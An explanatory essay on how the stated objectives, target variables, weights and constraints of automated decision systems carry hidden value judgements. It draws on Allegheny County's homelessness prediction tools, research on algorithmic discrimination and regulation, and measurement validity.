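# How stated objectives in automated decision systems can hide value judgements

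## How a goal becomes a formula

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Government agencies use these systems to work out who qualifies for a benefit, employers use them to screen job applicants, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. In the first, programmers translate rules written by officials into code. The second kind imitates people's past judgements, as when a program marks essays the way teachers marked earlier ones. The third uses patterns in old records to predict an outcome, such as a missed loan payment, and the organisation acts on the forecast. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can also make or recommend such decisions.

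Software of any kind needs more exact instructions than people usually give each other. A city council can resolve to "reduce homelessness" and trust its staff to work out what that means. Before a computer can act on the same resolution, someone has to settle what to count, which decisions are available, what limits apply, which data to use and where to set the threshold between no and yes. These choices make up the *specification*. Its central part is the *objective function*, the formula whose value the builders want the system to make as large or as small as possible.

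Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has built software to pursue this aim more than once. Its Department of Human Services and the researchers who work with it have published their methods, so the steps are fairly easy to follow.

### From policy aim to running system

The aim can mean more than one thing. In December 2025 the UK government's *National plan to halve long-term rough sleeping and prevent homelessness* set out three pledges for England: to halve the number of long-term rough sleepers, to end the unlawful use of bed-and-breakfast rooms for families, and to stop more households from becoming homeless. A government could keep any one of these and break the other two. US federal law has more than one definition of "homeless", according to the National Center for Homeless Education's *Understanding and Navigating Federal Definitions of Homelessness* (2025).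 Public schools count a child as homeless if the family lost its home and moved in with relatives. Most federally funded housing programmes count that child only if the family is about to lose that place too and has nowhere to go, or is fleeing violence.

Díaz, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, interpret the aim as reducing long shelter stays. The median stay in the county lasts about two weeks, but 20% of shelter users account for 64% of the nights. On this interpretation, giving a subsidised flat to someone who would have left the shelter within weeks does nothing to reduce homelessness, so the county should look for newcomers who are likely to stay a long time.

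Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, focused on an earlier stage, when tenants faced eviction but still had a home. The county already paid some tenants' overdue rent. To get the money, a tenant had to know about the helpline, call it, and wait in a first-come, first-served queue. Vajiac and colleagues wanted the county to approach the tenants most likely to become homeless, whether or not they had called. They spent months with county staff working out what the department needed before they built anything.

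Next they needed a *target variable*, the recorded outcome that builders train a predictive system to predict. Theirs was whether a tenant would use homelessness services, such as a shelter, within 12 months. This is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about. It misses people who sleep on friends' sofas, in cars or on the street and never go to a shelter. Vajiac and colleagues thought the gap tolerable in Pittsburgh's climate, because most homeless people there go to a shelter at some point in the winter, and any 12-month window includes a winter.

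The data came from court files and county and state records between 2012 and 2023, which covered evictions, shelter stays, mental health care, benefits and contact with child welfare. The team used these records to compute roughly 7,000 facts about each person. The pool included only tenants who had an active eviction case from the previous four months and were not already homeless.

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, divide the formal problem into the decisions available, the objective and the constraints. For the rent money the division is simple. Let xᵢ be 1 if the county offers help to tenant i and 0 if it doesn't, and let rᵢ be the predicted chance that tenant i will use homelessness services within a year. The county then chooses the x's so as to

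maximise r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ, subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 100.

The top line is the objective function, which means "pick the people at highest risk". The limit of 100 is a *constraint*, a condition that every permitted decision must meet, even if that gives a worse result on the objective. It reflects the number of people the department could help in a month. Constraints can also express ethical requirements. For its live test, the team chose the best-performing model that met its equity goals. One goal was for the list to include a larger share of the Black tenants who become homeless than of the white tenants who do.

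The r's depend on an earlier objective function. To produce these predictions, the team had to fit a model to past cases, which means finding the settings that minimize some measure of its errors. So a predictive system usually has at least two objectives, one for learning from past cases and one for acting on the predictions, and a public description may cover only one of them.

Where an organisation has several goals, the formula also needs *weights*, which are numbers that set how much each goal or group counts relative to the others. Allegheny County uses weights in a different system, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which ranks people who are already homeless for a limited stock of longer-term housing. In 2019 the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households and had about 800 units to offer. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment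 (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), the system predicts four possible outcomes for a person who stays unhoused for the next 12 months: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and further homelessness. In the current version, further homelessness makes up half of the score and each of the other outcomes makes up one sixth, according to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026).

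A *threshold* is the score at which the decision changes. For the rent money, it is the score of the hundredth person on the list, so a tenant's chances depend on who else is in trouble that month. The housing assessment gives scores from 1 to 10, and single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get a place.

Once the housing score is calculated, a member of the department's staff decides whom to refer for a flat, and colleagues can argue for anyone whose score seems wrong. Vajiac and colleagues first ran their rental assistance model silently alongside the existing process. Of the 100 tenants on its list in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services within the year, about ten times the rate the team would expect from names drawn at random. Only 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance.

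The county later piloted the model, and its officials noticed that the formula did not fully match the aim. Erin Dalton, who directs the department, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that people at very high risk probably need more than money, while families with children can often stay housed with financial help alone. Under the formula above, the money goes to the people at highest risk, but the county originally asked who would benefit most from it, and these may be different people.

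### Where the value judgements go

Many of the choices in a specification, normally including the programming language, matter to nobody outside the project. Philosophers of science have a useful test for identifying the ones that deserve more attention. A choice is *value-laden* if someone with the same evidence and resources could reasonably have chosen differently, and if the reasonable alternatives differ in their effects on things people care about.

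Under this test, a choice can be value-laden whatever the motive behind it. An analyst might choose a 12-month window because the records are annual, without considering fairness or need. The choice is still value-laden if a window of three months or three years would have put different families on the list. A *value judgement*, by contrast, is a judgement about what is good, fair or more important, which data alone cannot settle. The analyst may never have made one, but she would need one to defend her window to a family that just missed out.

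An organisation can publish its objective and still leave such a judgement hidden, in three ways.

An organisation may make a value judgement outside the formula, by choosing which options the formula compares. That choice is harder to notice when the list of options looks natural. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that wants to minimise what it pays for cloth. The calculation recommends a new factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula doesn't include safety, and nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the designer was unaware of the conditions or left them out on purpose. In Allegheny County, the rent formula compares tenants whose landlords have gone to court, so it leaves out tenants who move out before that point. The comparison also leaves out whether the county should pay for 200 people a month instead of 100.

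A value judgement can also sit inside the formula and look like a technical choice. Vajiac and colleagues tested more than 5,000 versions of their model, and a central measure was "precision at 100", the share of the 100 people on the list who go on to use homelessness services. The measure is sensible for a programme with 100 places, but it counts every correct name the same, and people who have been homeless before are much easier to predict. One of the two best models found 55% of the people who were about to become homeless again and only 4% of those about to become homeless for the first time, although the two groups were about equal in size. Under the existing process, in the one period for which the team gives figures, over 80% of the tenants who received help had never been homeless. Switching to the model could therefore move money from people who have never been homeless to people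 who have. There may be good reasons to do that, and Vajiac and colleagues report the figures openly and were looking into separate models for the two groups. But a council member who heard only that the team had aimed for high precision at 100 could not have guessed that the model might change who gets help in this way.

Sometimes a choice is published without the reasons for it. The department publishes a lot about its housing assessment, including the fact that homelessness counts for half of the score. It explains that it added homelessness because its housing programmes are good at preventing further homelessness, and the old score was little better than chance at identifying who would face it. But it gives no reason for choosing a half rather than a third or three quarters. Among single people with the highest score, the update reduces the share of women from 30% to 23%, which the department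 attributes to men's higher risk of homelessness (38% within a year, against 26% for women). It judges that the update does not substantially shift the allocation overall. A women's shelter that disagreed with the weighting would have no published reasoning to respond to.

Reports can give the reasons for such choices. The first version of the same system left future homelessness out of the score, and the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) explained why. The records show contact with shelters and outreach workers rather than homelessness itself, and the models built to predict it were less accurate than the others. A critic can dispute those reasons, as the department in effect did when it changed the score.

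An *algorithmic audit*, in which someone other than a system's builders examines its data, training procedure, decision rule or results, helps with some of this. The county commissioned one from a firm called Eticas before the housing assessment went live, and Eticas found few concerns about fairness between groups. An auditor can measure who gains and who loses from a weight of one half, but can't recover the reasons for that weight from the code if nobody recorded them.

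### Four households

Real systems are too detailed to work through by hand, so this example is invented. A city has enough money to help two of four households facing eviction. Suppose the city knows all the relevant figures exactly, which no real city does.

| Household | Chance of eviction without help | Chance of eviction with help | Shelter cost if evicted ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 10,000 |
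| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 8,000 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 30,000 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.50 | 12,000 |

The numbers in the table are made up, and the example assumes that everyone at the city hall accepts them, that the predictions are unbiased, and that the records are complete. Even so, the staff can't say which two households should get the money until they decide what "reduce homelessness" means. If they want software to choose the households, they also have to write that decision down.

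People disagree about whether writing down an objective exposes its value judgements or hides them, and so about what it does for *accountability*, the duty to explain and justify decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see merit in both positions. An explicit target can force officials to state a judgement they would otherwise have left vague. Dalton makes a similar point about her county, where the older process depended partly on phone calls and on who had an advocate. But a target also has to cover everything the organisation cares about. Designers often combine several goals into one composite number, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say "is rarely subject to robust debate". Laufer and colleagues worry that the result then looks objective and complete to the people who rely on it.

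## The case for requiring organisations to state their objectives

One detailed defence of written objectives comes from research on discrimination. Suppose a woman applies for a sales job, the firm rejects her, and she sues. The court has to find out why the firm preferred someone else. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that this is very hard when a manager made the choice, but could be much easier when software did, provided the law makes firms keep the right records.

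US law forbids two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason. A police department that sets a minimum running speed for recruits, for example, may have to show that the job requires it.

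### Why managers make poor witnesses

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a woman suing a real estate company that rejected her and has hired more men than women. Her lawyers point out that she has more years of schooling than the men who got jobs. The company replies that it cares more about work experience, and the men have more of that. Her lawyers say the company thought of this reason afterwards. The company has no written hiring rule. Its managers looked at each application and formed an impression, and in court none of them admits any wrongdoing.

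The managers may be lying, or they may not know why they chose as they did. In one experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her team had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the person gave no reason, 60% of people agreed, compared with 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request. In another set of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were around, and afterwards they insisted that the others had made no difference. If people can be this wrong about a small decision they made minutes ago, a manager's sincere account of last year's hiring may be unreliable too.

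### What an auditor can learn from the records

Suppose the company had used software to rank its applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The *trainer* uses records of past employees to produce the *screener*, which gives each new applicant a score. A manager can say she wants "good workers" without defining the term, but nobody can run the trainer without specifying what it should predict, such as first-year sales.

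The woman's lawyers would ask for both programs and the data. In the imagined trial, their experts find that the screener treats men and women with the same record alike, but that the first-year sales target leads the company to hire fewer women. When they use sales over the first two years instead, the disadvantage for women disappears and the company's total sales hardly change. The company would struggle to defend its original target. The experts can learn what the software does by running it, so they don't have to read the code or guess at anyone's motives.

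A company might choose a harmless-looking target because it keeps women out. It could pick punctuality, for example, and say that it values punctuality most. But if its records show that it ignored punctuality in years of performance reviews and promotions, that claim looks false.

An auditor can check other human choices besides the target, such as which facts about applicants the trainer may use. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white Americans attend at higher rates, but ignore two-year colleges. Or it might record which high school applicants went to but not their grades, so the software can't identify a strong student who went to a weak school. An auditor can compare these choices with what other firms in the industry collect.

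The past cases used to train a system can also mislead. In an extreme example, a firm deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while, so that its records make the whole group look bad. An auditor who has the full list of past applicants can see that the people hired were not representative of the group. If the builders trained the system badly, in a way that hurts one group, the auditor can repeat the training with the same target, inputs and data, and see whether the result is much more accurate.

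Kleinberg and colleagues show mathematically that these choices account for any discrimination the screener adds. Any remaining gap comes from conditions outside the screener, such as unequal schools.

Repeating the training gives a fairly definite answer, but trying out other targets works only for outcomes the firm recorded. If the real estate company never recorded whether clients came back, the experts can't work out whom it would have hired with repeat business as the goal.

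The same records also make it possible to measure how much pursuing one goal sets back another. Kleinberg and colleagues used survey data on 4,274 white and 469 Black Americans who had attended a four-year college. They predicted who would finish with a grade average below 2.75 and simulated a college that admits the half predicted to do better. When the models were compared at the same rate of low grades, 14% of admitted students, 7% of those admitted were Black under a model that ignored race and 19% under a model that could use it.

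The comparison shows what the college loses in this case by following a rule against using race, though such a rule may look like a basic safeguard. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that the comparison can settle whether the college should use race or how much it should care about grades. The law may settle part of this, because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

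All this depends on records that many organisations don't keep. Storing them could be expensive for a search engine or an online advertiser, whose data change constantly. Public agencies often buy their software from companies that want to keep its workings secret. Kleinberg and colleagues think the cost could be worth paying, and note that after the 2008 financial crisis US law required firms to record every transaction in a $400 trillion market for swaps. They also warn that without such rules, software could make discrimination even harder to detect. In a follow-up, the legal scholar Sunstein (2020) and his co-authors accept that the way organisations use algorithms today can increase the risk of discrimination.

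### A model in which discrimination disappears

Three of the same researchers helped to turn the argument into mathematics. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, start with a society that has to choose people for a limited number of places, such as jobs or loans. Each person belongs to group 0 or to group 1, the disadvantaged one, and has other characteristics w, such as education. Let θ(g,w) be the average outcome, say productivity, for people in group g with characteristics w. Let P(g,w) be their share of the population, and t(g,w) the chance that one of them gets a place. Society then chooses t so as to

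maximise Σ ψ(g) × θ(g,w) × t(g,w) × P(g,w), subject to Σ t(g,w) × P(g,w) ≤ C.

The sums run over every combination of g and w. C is the number of places as a share of the population. The weights ψ(0) and ψ(1) represent how much society values the outcomes of each group. If ψ(1) is 1.25 and ψ(0) is 1, a worker from the disadvantaged group who would produce 8 units counts as producing 10, and ranks ahead of a worker from the other group who would produce 9.

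If society builds the whole system itself, the weights it gives to different groups should not affect how it trains the predictive model. It should use all the data to make the most accurate predictions it can, then set a lower threshold for the group it wants to favour. This keeps the value judgement about groups in the thresholds, where it is visible.

Usually, though, private firms build the system, and some of them are prejudiced. In the model, a prejudiced firm counts the output of disadvantaged workers at less than its full value. The regulator doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which characteristics predict productivity. Its only power is to ban firms from using certain characteristics, including group membership.

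In a hypothetical case, a firm counts the output of disadvantaged workers at half its value. The law stops it from considering group membership, so it has to judge applicants by the average for people like them.

| Applicants | Average output | Share from disadvantaged group | Average value to the prejudiced firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a diploma | 10 | 20% | 9.0 |
| Without a diploma | 6 | 60% | 4.2 |
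| With a diploma, from the east side | 10 | 90% | 5.5 |
| Without a diploma, from the west side | 6 | 10% | 5.7 |

If the firm can use only the diploma, it prefers people who have one, just as an unprejudiced firm would. If it can also use the address, it prefers west-siders without a diploma to east-siders with one, even though the west-siders produce less. The regulator would therefore like to ban the use of addresses. But in another job, where people live might affect how well they work, and a ban would then make honest firms' predictions worse. A regulator that can't tell these cases apart has to compromise, which leaves some discrimination in place.

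Disclosure solves this problem if it covers the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then check whether address helps to predict output in this job. If it doesn't, the regulator bans it, along with group membership, and allows everything that does help. The prejudiced firm has to rank people in the same order as an unprejudiced firm with the same prediction problem, so the two firms pick the same people if they have the same number of places to fill.

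Rambachan and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of prejudiced firms that decide differently from an unprejudiced firm in the same position, and this share falls to zero. The proof requires that characteristics associated with lower output be more common in the disadvantaged group, which is also true in the first two rows of the table. The firm's prejudice then favours the same characteristics as an unprejudiced firm's ranking, so it can't change the order.

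Publishing the decision rule alone achieves nothing in this model, because the regulator would see that the firm uses addresses but not whether it has a good reason to. Laws that require disclosure of only the final formula may have the same problem.

The zero also depends on the generous assumptions that firms obey the rules, that the regulator learns the exact truth from the data, and that group membership adds no information once the relevant characteristics are known. The last assumption can easily fail. Kleinberg and colleagues describe managers who give every woman the lowest rating, however well she works. Software without data on workers' sex has to treat a low rating as equally informative for everyone, whereas software with that data will learn to ignore the ratings for women.

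A regulator may also be unable to get full disclosure, because the model is too complex or the law protects it as a trade secret. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, studied what a regulator can do with only a simple summary of the model. They built a credit-scoring model from the records of more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 facts about each. Without regulation, a lender using it would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the regulator set limits based on a summary of the model's average behaviour, and almost to zero when the summary focused on the variables most closely tied to differences between the groups. Requiring the lender to use a very simple, fully transparent model reduced the gap by only 1 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

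This is encouraging for regulators who can't see everything. But to design the better summary, the regulator had to know in advance that it was worried about a gap between these groups. The same summary might reveal little about a value judgement nobody thought to look for.

### When people disagree about the outcome

In the model so far, the firm and the regulator may value the groups differently, but they agree that θ measures what matters. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is important and that it fails in some settings. They give the example of employers, who may disagree about what makes a good employee. They also mention a health-care program that predicted the cost of treating patients, where others would have wanted it to predict how ill the patients were.

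Without this agreement, the result means much less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a police department that uses software to help it hire. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at getting on with the community. Suppose one department trains its software to predict arrests, and another trains its software to predict good relations with residents. Both disclose everything and pass the audit. By Rambachan and colleagues' definition, neither discriminates, because each makes the same choices as an unprejudiced department with the same goal. Yet they hire different people and police their cities differently, and residents cannot learn from the audit which department they should want.

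The audit at least makes the disagreement easier to see, because residents who learn that the department favours applicants likely to make more arrests can object to that specific objective.

Bail is a good example of how much researchers can learn about decisions when the goal is in doubt. After an arrest, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared judges' decisions in New York with the predictions of a model trained on past cases.

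The comparison is difficult because the records show only what released defendants did, and nobody knows whether those in jail would have committed crimes if released. To address this, the researchers relied partly on cases reaching judges almost at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, and the lenient ones release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed. The behaviour of those people helps to show what would happen under a different rule.

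In a simulation, following the model's ranking could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are estimates of what is possible, and no court has to achieve them in practice. A city could take the gain as less crime, fewer people in jail, or some of each, and the model doesn't determine which it should prefer.

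A judge might object that the model had an easier job because it had to predict only one outcome, while she has to consider several. Perhaps she cares most about violent crime, or about racial inequality, and accepts an increase in minor offences in return. Economists call the things a decision-maker cares about but the model leaves out *omitted payoffs*. If they are important, a judge can look worse than the model only because she was pursuing different aims.

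The researchers therefore checked some of these other goals. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that a court could get these gains while also reducing racial disparities. This is strong evidence that judges were not giving up some overall safety to prevent violence or treat racial groups more equally.

It doesn't rule out every other aim. A judge may consider whether a defendant in jail would lose their job, or who would look after their children. Researchers can test a goal once someone has named it and found data on it, but they can't show that their list of goals is complete. Rambachan and colleagues ask whether misconduct before trial is all that should count in these decisions.

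### Telling the public what the system is for

In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) argues that harm from AI usually comes from disagreement about goals. The system does what its owners want, but other people want something else. He criticises the view that such harm means the optimisation went wrong and engineers should fix it. Somebody had to choose the objective and enter it into a computer, and that person normally works for whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy.

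*The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025) gives the example of software that filters out job applicants who are likely to join a union. The software could be very accurate, and it might treat men and women, and Black and white applicants, exactly alike. An auditor looking for poor training or racial bias would have nothing to report, but many applicants would be angry to learn what the software was predicting.

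Kasy concludes that the public mostly needs to know the decision problem: what the system maximises, which data it uses, and which actions it chooses between. People can discuss these things without understanding how a neural network works. Kasy also proposes democratic control over the objectives. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on that proposal, but the proposal does change who should get the information. Kleinberg and colleagues have courts and expert witnesses in mind, and Rambachan and colleagues a regulator, while Kasy wants the people affected by the decisions to be able to take part.

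A short description of a system's aim can reveal a lot. "This program predicts who will join a union" is enough to start an argument. But a short, accurate description can still leave out what people most need to know. For example, people could not tell who would lose out under Allegheny County's rental assistance model from its stated aim alone. They also needed the results for each group.

Blattner and colleagues' lending results support the same conclusion. With the same borrowers, data and purpose, the lender's gap in approvals ranged from 4.5 points to almost nothing, depending on the limits the regulator set. So the public needs to see the decision problem, including those limits, as well as the results.

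Language models raise a further difficulty, because the claim that software forces an organisation to be specific is much weaker for them. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about software that learns to predict a particular outcome, and they say that other kinds need their own analysis. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applications may never choose an outcome. The company that trained the chatbot chose its objective, which Kasy describes as a weighted mix of predicting the next word and getting high ratings from people. That company probably wasn't thinking about this job, or about hiring. The employer may state its own aim only in a sentence or two of instructions, which could be as vague as "find good workers".

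### The comparison with human discretion

These doubts about formulas need to be weighed against the alternative. If an agency gives up its software, people will make the decisions, and people hide their aims too. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, mostly on a few items such as the applicant's name and current job. Nobody had published the weight they gave to each item. A judge who sets bail doesn't have to say how much extra crime would justify keeping one more person in jail.

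I think this reply defeats one common argument.

Rejecting a formula because it contains value judgements achieves nothing if the alternative also contains them and leaves them unrecorded. The bail study also suggests that discretion can be harmful. If its estimates are roughly right, New York's judges were jailing many people without improving safety.

The reply doesn't show that any particular formula is fair, or even that it is open to inspection. The advantages Kleinberg and colleagues describe depend on stored data, access for outsiders and someone with the skill to run the tests. A company that keeps its software secret offers none of these, while a judge sits in a courtroom and may have to give reasons that a higher court can review. If a whole city adopts one formula, a mistake in its objective also affects every case in which the formula is used, whereas one judge's odd priorities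 affect only the cases that reach her.

Human decisions are also less closed to outsiders than the reply implies. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified disparities in both. The method would flag an employer that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the employer intended and whether or not it considered group membership. This reduces the need to prove what a manager was thinking. But someone still has to say what "similarly qualified" means, and so what the job is for. When a manager makes the decisions, researchers may have to supply that definition themselves, but an employer that uses predictive software has already had to choose one, and researchers can ask to see it.

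In practice, many organisations use both software and human judgement. Allegheny County's staff can argue for someone whose housing score seems wrong, and a judge can ignore a risk prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that good records would show when people overruled the software. If staff also wrote down why, an agency would gradually collect examples of what its officials care about but its formula leaves out.

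## Choosing the outcome to predict

The invented city can help two of its four households facing eviction. Its software could rank them in at least three ways.

| Rank households by | A | B | C | D | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of eviction without help | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A and D |
| Drop in that chance if the city helps | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | B and C |
| Expected shelter cost without help ($) | 8,000 | 4,800 | 15,000 | 8,400 | C and D |

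The figures in the last row are the chance of eviction multiplied by the cost of shelter.

The mayor could truthfully announce any of these as "reducing homelessness", because help makes eviction less likely for every household. But if the city faced the same four households a hundred times, it could expect to prevent 30 evictions by helping A and D, 45 by helping C and D, and 65 by helping B and C.

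Household A is still in more danger than B or C, and someone could reasonably think that a city shouldn't pass over people in danger because they are hard to help. Giving money to whoever responds to it most can also have ugly results. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how some US universities use predictions to hand out financial aid. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university could split the money among four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, collect the rest of their tuition, and end up $240,000 better off over four years.

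Ranking by shelter cost doesn't save the most money. It selects C and D, and helping them saves an expected $9,900 in shelter costs, while helping B and C saves $10,700, because help does so much more for B than for D. A city might choose this ranking to protect its budget, which is a judgement about what matters. If it cared only about money, though, it would also be making a factual mistake, by assuming that help saves the most where costs are highest.

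Cities often can't rank people by how much help would change their chances. Their records show what happened to a household with help or without it, never both, so cities need an experiment or careful statistics to estimate the difference. Past evictions and shelter bills are much easier to find, which makes them tempting outcomes to predict.

### Constructs and measurements

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use ideas from the social sciences to distinguish disagreement about what people want from bad measurement of something they agree on. A *construct* is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. An *operationalisation* is a way of inferring it from things they can observe. A team that chooses a target variable is usually operationalising a construct, even if nobody on the team uses those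 terms.

Every operationalisation depends on assumptions. Suppose a researcher uses income to measure socioeconomic status. She assumes that the two go together, which is false for a wealthy artist who earns little. She also assumes that she has measured income correctly. The UK's Universal Credit system measured income by adding up the wages that reached a claimant's bank account during a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 a month, on 30 March and again on 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

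One test of a measure is its *reliability*, or whether it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness, of a type based on pupils' test scores, gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

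A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent and is useful for studying that concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and the last column of this table applies each one to Allegheny County's rental assistance model, which predicted whether a tenant would use homelessness services within a year.

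| Aspect of validity | General question | Example for the county's target |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Would a caseworker recognise these people as homeless? |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | What about people who sleep in cars? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Do outreach workers find the same people? |
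| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Does it partly measure who lives near a shelter? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went into neither the measure nor its design? | Are the people it counts in worse health? |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already believe? | Does it rise when rents rise? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Do some tenants avoid shelters and so miss out on help? |

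Validity is a matter of degree, so none of these questions gives a simple pass or fail.

Checking one measure against another works only if the second is sound. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts, counts people as reoffenders if police arrest them again within two years. Its scores would probably match those of other programs that use arrests, but all these programs would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include arrests of innocent people. *Is Well-being a Number?* makes a similar criticism of psychology, where researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against other questionnaires or easily observed behaviour.

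Accuracy tests have the same weakness. Builders normally test a model on records from the same source as its training data. Passi and Barocas point out that if police arrest one group too often, the test data will contain the same errors, and the model will look accurate when it repeats them.

The same questions apply to the scores a language model gives, even if its user never chose a target variable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that people use as judges.

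Better measurement can resolve only some disagreements. Suppose two analysts agree that homelessness means having no home of one's own, but disagree about whether shelter records capture it. More data might settle that, but it won't help if one of them thinks a family living with relatives is homeless and the other doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach regard disputes over what a construct means as disputes about values. They want people to have these disputes openly, because the public can't easily join an argument that experts conduct in mathematics.

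### The value judgement in a definition

A statement that looks like an ordinary fact can hide such a dispute. One example is the statement that long commutes go with lower well-being, which the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a *mixed claim* in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* It reports a statistical relationship, but the definition of one of the variables, well-being, presupposes a value judgement.

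Psychologists define well-being in at least three ways: as a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well, which includes things like competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. The parents of a newborn might do badly by the first definition and well by the second. A psychologist who picks one is taking a view about what makes a life go well. Alexandrova argues that the psychologist may do this without noticing if she uses the standard questionnaire in her field, because she then adopts the judgement that the founders of that line of research made.

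"Need" is ambiguous in the same way. If a hospital says that patients with high scores need more care, it could mean that they are sicker, that treatment would help them more, or that they will cost more to treat. A data analyst who uses the industry's usual target accepts someone else's choice among these meanings, much as the psychologist does.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) quotes two dangers that Alexandrova sees in mixed claims. Researchers may fail to notice the value judgement and so present it with the authority of science, or they may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. She recommends that researchers keep making such claims but state their assumptions openly, check whether those assumptions hold up across disagreements, and consult the people concerned.

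The check is demanding, as the four households show. None of them appears in all three of the city's lists, so whichever household gets the money, it would have gone to a different one under at least one reasonable definition.

Peters thinks a simpler remedy may be enough. Researchers can state the definition as a condition, as in "if need means expected cost, then these patients need the most care." Readers can accept that statement whatever they think of the definition. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions to study, and that scientists have useful knowledge for making the choice. Psychologists who have seen what happens to children in orphanages, for example, have learned how much attachment matters. Peters replies that philosophers or elected officials could set the definitions and ask scientists for advice.

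Conditional statements would make reports about automated decision systems more honest, but they can't settle what a system should do. Even if a researcher publishes results for three definitions of need, a hospital with limited places still has to decide who gets them.

### How data teams choose a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness*, by Passi and Barocas, follows a project at CarCorp, a subsidiary of a large US company called DataVector in the paper. One of the two researchers worked at DataVector as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. CarCorp sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its manager hoped to "improve the quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

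Nobody could say exactly what lead quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and settled on predicting which dealer would be most likely to finance each person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team didn't have enough data.

Credit scores seemed a reasonable substitute, because dealers rely on them heavily. But CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Different suppliers used different, overlapping ranges. Then the business analysts mentioned that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team simplified the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

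It didn't work because too many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, where the best models sorted them only slightly better than chance. The team considered buying more data but couldn't tell in advance whether it would help, and two months later the company halted the project. By the time an analyst explained the failure as a difficulty in telling low credit scores apart, predicting those scores had more or less replaced the original goal.

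Each step made practical sense, but together they changed what would happen to borrowers. Someone with a score of 480 might still have reached a dealer willing to lend to them under the first plan, but under the second, CarCorp would not have recommended that person to anyone. However, the first plan would have sent dealers the kinds of people they had approved before, which could preserve their prejudices. Passi and Barocas don't think either plan is clearly fairer. They find it striking that the team never explicitly debated the ethics, and that the available data, cost and business needs did far more to shape the target.

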